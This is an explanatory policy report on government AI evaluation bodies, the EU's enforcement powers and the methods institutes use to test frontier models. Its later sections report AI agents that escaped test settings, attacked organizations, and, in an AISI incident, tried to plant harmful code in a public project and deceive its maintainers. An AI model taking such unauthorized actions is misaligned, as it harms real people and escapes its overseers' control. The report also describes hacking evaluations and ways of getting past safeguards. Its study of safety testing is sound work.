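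Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It deals with advanced models in two steps. First, federal agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what a model can do in a cyberattack, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, makes the formal decision about each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

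Second, a developer that joins the voluntary scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order gives nobody the power to block a release. The law firm Alston & Bird points out in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses, permits or clearance in advance.

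The center's role in this is unclear. Washington Technology includes NIST, the center's parent agency, among the agencies that build the classified process, but *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott, assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The lists may differ because they mix agencies that lead with agencies that advise. According to BGR, the signed version, unlike the draft, included the commerce secretary in the consultations.

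According to NIST, the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, so other bodies were always likely to handle most of a classified process. Some administration officials nevertheless complained that the order had set up a new group to do what the center was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center. In July, however, Transformer wrote that the center would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for models.

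### What the center stopped publishing

In the week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In reply, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and did not dispute the account. The center continued to test models and share the results inside the government.

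The halt was only partial at first, since NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The officials may have objected mainly to public reports on American models, or they may have cleared this one. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. The order's 60-day deadline passed at the start of August, but in November the Associated Press still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

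The halt applied to reports about particular models, which covered how capable they are, how easily their safeguards fail and how they compare with rivals, rather than to all research. The center's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation came out under the "Super Intelligence" name, so it is very unlikely to be older than late September, and it tops a recent list of news from NIST. It advises organizations that train and test models, and it doesn't expose any company to an awkward comparison. Developers can still learn from the center how to run a careful test, but a hospital or foreign government that wants to know how a given American model performed has to rely on the developer, private evaluators or the British institute.

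Some of this secrecy can be defended. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker, and tests for weapons knowledge may draw on classified information. These are reasons to leave passages out of a report, or to delay it until the developer has fixed the problem, but they hardly justify withholding the general findings from the public.

Cairncross's office has also kept the new voluntary testing framework from the public. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the office declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

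### Money and the bills in Congress

The Associated Press reported that the US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it also counted half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying out over two years. By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times as much money. It also had more than three times as many staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

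A small budget matters more here than in most government offices, because developers want to hire the people who can test frontier models, and long tests use a great deal of computing power. Transformer still credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so the budget may not yet have lowered the quality of its staff. But it limits how many models they can examine and how thoroughly.

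Two bills under discussion in the summer of 2026 would change the center's position:

- **The AI Security and Innovation Act** would write the center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee worked through the bill in late June. Members wanted to add more money, but a procedural rule kept them to a ceiling that the appropriations committee had set. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST.
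- **The Great American AI Act**, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license private organizations to audit AI models. Developers would have to have a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. By July the draft had little chance in that Congress, because most Democrats found its limits on state AI laws too broad.

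Some lawmakers have considered putting the center in the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon instead of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not always welcome an office that finds faults in American products. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

In June OpenAI asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the sophistication of the center's tests. A company that expects some form of government testing has good reason to prefer a civilian office it already knows to a classified process under intelligence officials. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the center is tough on developers, though it suggests that the tests are competent.

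The more modest of the two bills might do more for the center's independence. An extra $10 million would help, but a later administration could still ignore the center's results. Putting the center's duties in law would at least make it harder to abolish, and an official who told it to stop performing one of those duties would have to explain why. Neither bill, as Transformer describes them, would require a developer to act on the center's findings.

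### Closer to the White House

The administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The center remains formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, told the news agency that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make these decisions.

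Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be settled with discretion and secrecy, and so neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His comments appear in the longer, Spanish version of the story, Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. He cites the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October to coordinate federal policy. They include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Its other two leaders run the Federal Trade Commission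 and the government's personnel office.

Other people think that proximity to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Independence is of little use if nobody listens to the center's results. The strongest evidence for their view is how little influence the center had without that proximity in 2026, when its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested the model in question only days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, none of this had much influence. The outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

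The center's formal place in the Commerce Department did not shield its technical staff from political pressure either, if that was the aim. Before anyone reported the new arrangement, the White House dismissed Burns, had the announcement about Google, xAI and Microsoft taken down, and stopped the model reports.

Leung advises the British prime minister, and developers publish findings from her institute. An institute can therefore be close to the head of government and still do work that others can see, so closeness alone cannot explain the American trouble. It is more useful to ask whether testers can publish a result the government dislikes, and whether the director can be dismissed for it. By June 2026 the US center had given up some of its freedom to publish, and after April a new director would have had reason to doubt that the job was secure. British protections also rest on custom,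 and no public dispute between the institute and Downing Street has yet tested them.

Both sides in the American dispute base their arguments partly on predictions. The Associated Press account gives no example of the White House altering a finding, and no new money had arrived.

### Outside auditors and the clearinghouse

Private evaluators might do some of the testing if government institutes lack money and independence. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

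An evaluator inside a company could see things that government testers don't see in a short trial before release, such as how a model behaves during training. But the companies can restrict what evaluators see or stop using them altogether. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord. In the Associated Press story, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asks what role government testing would still have if the largest developers hire their own evaluators.

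In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Siegel Singh and her colleague Nicholas Garcia propose taking the choice of auditor away from the companies. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor when a developer needed an audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that a harsh report would lose them the next contract.

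Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to give federal agencies a role in overseeing private auditors, rather than simply create a bigger government testing agency, because they doubt that such an agency could stay neutral. They expect two Supreme Court decisions, taken together, to erode neutral technical oversight by government. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

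The plan deals well with the conflict of interest between auditor and client, which the companies' pledges leave in place. But its fees are opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad report could stay out unless customers, insurers or a later law made an audit hard to avoid. The Great American AI Act is stronger on participation, since it would require developers to have an auditor. It seems possible to combine the two by making audits compulsory and not letting developers pick their auditors. The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, however, and a president who could dismiss its leaders could pressure it much as the White House has pressured the center.

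## Institutes built as networks, research units or regulators in other countries

Most other governments built on organizations they already had. France and India linked several of them into a network, as China did. Japan placed a small unit inside a public agency, Singapore inside a university and South Korea inside a research institute. The European Union gave the work to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office helps enforce the EU's AI law.

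### France, India and Canada

The French government created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, eleven days before China's association debuted in Paris. Its four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators (LNE, 2025). The economy ministry's business directorate and the secretariat for defence and national security steer the network.

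Like China's association, INESIA could draw on its members' staff from the start. One member, LNE, had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotic systems. That experience is useful, although testing a translation program is very different from testing whether a frontier model helps someone build a weapon.

INESIA's members took about a year to agree on a common program. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) describes the resulting roadmap, which has eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Several of them serve regulators. INESIA will supply testing tools to the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act, and its members are building an open-source library for checking detectors of AI-generated content. ANSSI leads a project to catalogue known attacks on AI products and prepare penetration tests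 for outside auditors to run.

Other projects deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and with "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. LeMagIT notes that outsiders generally have to rely on developers' own assessments of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. To counterbalance these assessments, INESIA's members want to build test data and compare ways of reducing the risks.

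To do that, they need access to models. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, said in Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence* that evaluation would remain unrealistic if developers refused to share information such as a model's parameters. He hopes that good French tests will make developers want to talk to Inria. In October 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research program on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The program could make his plan more credible, but developers could still refuse to give Inria access.

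The French design is also awkward for foreign partners. When France and Germany agreed in July 2026 to cooperate on evaluating advanced models, the French participants included INESIA and, separately, both of the bodies that steer it. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) also lists a German AI Safety and Security Institute among the participants but doesn't describe its staff, budget or legal status. The two governments announced no specific projects or funding.

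India announced its institute a day before France. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a center under the government's IndiaAI Mission works with universities, technology companies and international organizations such as UNESCO. The electronics ministry had consulted Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in October 2024, and had decided that the institute would focus on standards and identifying risks instead of regulation. The institute is supposed to use Indian data and study AI in the country's languages and social conditions, which a tester in London or San Francisco would probably neglect. Its initial budget may be only 200 million rupees, and some of its partners are in the industry whose products it studies.

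Canada's institute is better described as a government office with a research partner than as a network. It sits inside the federal innovation department and has its own budget of C$50 million over five years. It resembles a network because it works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, an existing research organization.

### Units inside an agency, university or ministry

Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. A council and a steering committee oversee a secretariat with six teams. The institute has about 23 people. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan.

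Foreign governments can therefore contact one institute and one director in Japan. Using an existing host also meant the government didn't have to create a new agency. But 23 people cannot do much original research on top of meetings, guidance and testing, which may be why Japan planned to use tests that others had developed. The institute may be stronger at diplomacy, since Japan had already led the G7's work on AI governance in 2023, as Araujo and colleagues point out.

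In May 2024, Singapore named the existing Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute. Nanyang Technological University had hosted the centre since 2022. The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and receives S$10 million a year.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, with plans for at least 30 staff. An existing research institute already has engineers and laboratories, which helps a new unit start quickly. But it also has its own priorities, and choosing it as host may offend rival institutions. Setting up a network instead may only postpone that dispute until the members divide up money or work.

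Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and put it inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Kenya is the only African country that agreed to join the International Network, but it has announced no details of an institute.

In the table, "unclear" means that public accounts give no firm answer. Some of the figures are plans or date from 2024.

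| Body | Host | Legal basis | Staff | Budget | Risks covered | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (INESIA) | None; two government bodies steer four members | Government decision | Unclear; members' employees | Unclear | Systemic risks, agents, security of AI products, AI-generated content | None known |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | Government program | Unclear | Possibly 200 million rupees at first | Risks in Indian social and linguistic conditions | None known |
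| Canada | Federal innovation department | Government decision | Unclear | C$50 million over five years | Advanced AI; details unclear | None known |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | About 23 | Unclear | Advanced AI | None |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Unclear | S$10 million a year | Unclear | None known |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision | At least 30 planned | 10–20 billion won a year planned | Unclear | None known |
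| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | Unclear | A$29.9 million over four years | Unclear | None known |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Unclear | €46.5 million to set up | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights | Yes, with fines for refusal |

These national bodies mostly produce guidance and tools. Japan writes common procedures, and France plans in its roadmap to produce data sets, software and methods. They publish some results through the International Network's joint tests, but none seems to publish regular reports on individual frontier models, as the US center used to.

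### What the EU can demand

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. All these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) divides this risk into the categories shown in the table. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to EUbusiness.

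A case can move from conversation to fine in six steps:

1. The AI Office discusses a model's risks with its developer. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.
2. It sends a formal request for information. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
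3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints outside experts. *Article 92*, as the European Commission publishes it, allows this when the information gathered is insufficient, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.
4. The Commission asks the developer to correct the problem. It can ask for compliance with the rules, for measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or for the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, according to SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024).
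5. It opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
6. It imposes a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A smaller company could in principle owe up to €15 million, while one with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. *Article 101*, also on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to fine a developer only if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld or falsified information, ignored a requested measure, or refused access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

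The Commission can skip some steps. A refusal to answer questions can lead to a fine without any evaluation. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. This power appears in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative act restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

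The same regulation gives EU testers a right to deeper access than institutes that rely on developers' voluntary cooperation can expect. They can ask for a model's parameters, its source code and the computers that run it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would record their work, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them.

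Outside experts must be independent of the developer. When choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules address the conflict of interest problem in private auditing in the United States. They may also leave fewer candidates, because people who know frontier models well have often worked with the companies that make them.

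### What the EU has used so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had publicly used only the information request. It sent the first requests in late August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. The news site Arab48 reported that the August recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission did not publish a list.

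Accidents during testing made the safety questions more pointed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then admitted that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests. In October the Commission confirmed that both companies were among those it had questioned, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

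On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how they had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission had their answers on 24 November.

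Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the AI Act covers these accidents. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

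The second argument, that the duty to assess risks already covers development, would make careless containment a breach even if nothing escaped. On the official's reading, it would be a breach only if something escaped and did damage in Europe. No court has decided the question, and developers facing large fines would have good reason to litigate it.

A more practical weakness of information requests is that a developer can report only what it knows. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups make the related complaint that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations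 and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

In September the European Commission said it was preparing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with safety evaluations, including tests of AI agents. It has not published any results from a compulsory evaluation of a frontier model.

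A regulator also has many other duties. The AI Office handles copyright complaints as well as weapons risks, and since 2 December it has shared enforcement of a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

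Those months coincide with a dispute between the EU and the US government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably provoke the same response. The Japanese and Canadian institutes are very unlikely to cause a dispute on that scale, because neither can impose fines.

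## How an institute obtains a model and tests it

The EU can compel a developer to hand over a model. Elsewhere an institute generally has to ask for access, unless the model is open-weight. A developer that agrees supplies a version of the model, usually before release and often with some safeguards switched off. The institute then chooses which risks to examine, runs and scores its tests, and reports to the company and to its own government. Some results may also become public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 and published enough about the hacking tests for outsiders to follow them closely.

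### Getting access

The US center's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the tests can take place in classified settings. Specialists from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The three new agreements brought the number of participating American developers to five. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

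NIST's announcement does not mention a minimum testing period or a duty to delay a release until the test results are available. A developer can presumably leave the arrangement as freely as it joined.

Britain also relies on voluntary agreements, but a developer's consent may not be enough to secure access. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organizations could use it. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. AISI could presumably have tested the public versions as an ordinary customer, but only after launch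 and with the safeguards on.

An unnamed US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quoted the letter in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both statements can be true if the Americans simply tested the model before AISI did.

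The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major developer of its own, so it would have few alternatives if the US reversed course again.

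### The version supplied

Testers often receive a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during its development. The company may keep training the model during testing, or release a later copy. After AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, which did better. A result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the version customers eventually use may be more capable.

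The time for testing can be short. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, had access to one set of unreleased checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. The developer switched off the filter on biological content for that week.

Developers also frequently give the US center models with reduced or absent safeguards. If a model refuses a request with its safeguards on, testers cannot tell whether it could have done what they asked. AISI has normally run its cyber tests with the developers' "classifiers", which detect and block dangerous requests, switched off. These tests show what someone could do with the model after getting past the classifiers or stealing the model, but not what an ordinary customer can do. News reports about such tests do not always make this clear.

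### Capture the flag

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by asking chatbots questions, then moved to "capture-the-flag" tasks, which security specialists also use for practice. The model works as an agent with a computer and tools, and must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

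A model's test results depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its abilities. Testers can improve the instructions, supply better tools or let the model work for longer. AISI measures the length of an attempt in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. It allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder flag tasks and up to 2.5 million for the easier ones.

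The institute also released software for this work, called Inspect, in May 2024. The main parts of an Inspect evaluation are a set of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and can give it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because anyone can use Inspect, another institute can rerun a published test on a different model without writing its own testing software. It still needs the tasks, though, which institutes often keep private.

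### An attack in 32 steps

Flag tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker must combine many skills over hours or weeks. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The agent starts by exploring the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts in April. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

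The agent failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because the agent got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment.

In May the institute reported that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

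Neither simulation had security staff watching or defending the network, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company, and planned new simulations with active monitoring and a response to the attack.

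### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten are enough to show that the April version could finish the attack, since a single success would show that. They are a poor guide to how often it would succeed. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with an observed result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

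Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, p is 0.3, and the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six successes in ten, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

Any true rate between 31% and 60% lies within both ranges, so the two versions could be equally good. But two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real, so it is better to compare the results directly. The two versions together finished nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. These results, from ten attempts each, therefore cannot establish that the newer version is better at The Last Ones.

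The newer version is probably still better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. But the two scores alone, 3 and 6, don't show that the model's ability doubled in a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version, or up to 4.2 billion tokens per version at the limit it used. Counting completed steps would improve the test using fewer tokens, because an attempt that fails at step 30 would then count for more than one that fails at step 5.

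The same arithmetic makes failures hard to interpret. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. At that rate, an attacker who can try a hundred times would very likely succeed.

### Question sets

Question sets are faster and cheaper than simulations. In October 2026 the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US center. The government chose the subject, and specialists wrote questions on topics such as designing molecules and making substances, where the same answer might help a drug company or someone making a weapon. Earlier sets had mostly consisted of requests for something plainly harmful, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

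Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was differed greatly from those of experts. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The researchers found no sign that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected this.

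Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but a question set alone cannot measure this. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

### Tests with people

*LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), hosted on Scale's research site, compared novices with and without access to language models on biology problems that could be solved at a computer, without a laboratory. The longest problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to the models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with the models also beat experts who had only the internet.

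The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, evidently because the novices didn't use them to full effect. A model's score when tested alone may therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner, though the gap could narrow as people get more practice using models.

Persuasion is another risk that testers can hardly measure without people. AISI worked with the University of Oxford and other institutions on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June 2026. The revised version reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control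 group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

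Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect a remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger may therefore matter less than the headline results suggest, though people who talk to a chatbot every day have many such conversations.

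These experiments are slow and need a lot of people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier one that had over 76,000 participants and covered 19 models. No institute could run an experiment that size in a week before a release. Governments can learn from studies with people what models in general can do, but the results will usually come too late to influence the release of a particular model.

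### Testing the safeguards

To test a model's safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them. They may measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers, or the time an expert needs to find a reliable way around the safeguards. In the biology study, whose participants were beginners, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and the information may have been less dangerous than participants thought, but the result suggests that the safeguards did little to stop people who were not experts at defeating them.

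Expert testers look for specific flaws that the developer can fix, like those OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding. The developer needs the details to fix a flaw, but publishing them too early would help attackers. The US agreements provide for sharing information with developers so they can make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

The public therefore sees only part of what the institute knows. AISI published the number of attempts, the token limits and the success rates for Mythos Preview, and described the simulations in a separate paper. Its report does not mention any changes Anthropic made to the model as a result.

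### Agents on the live internet

In July 2026, agents in an AISI evaluation took unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. This happened in ten of 122 runs, which used seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. The testers had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer noticed and refused the code.

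AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

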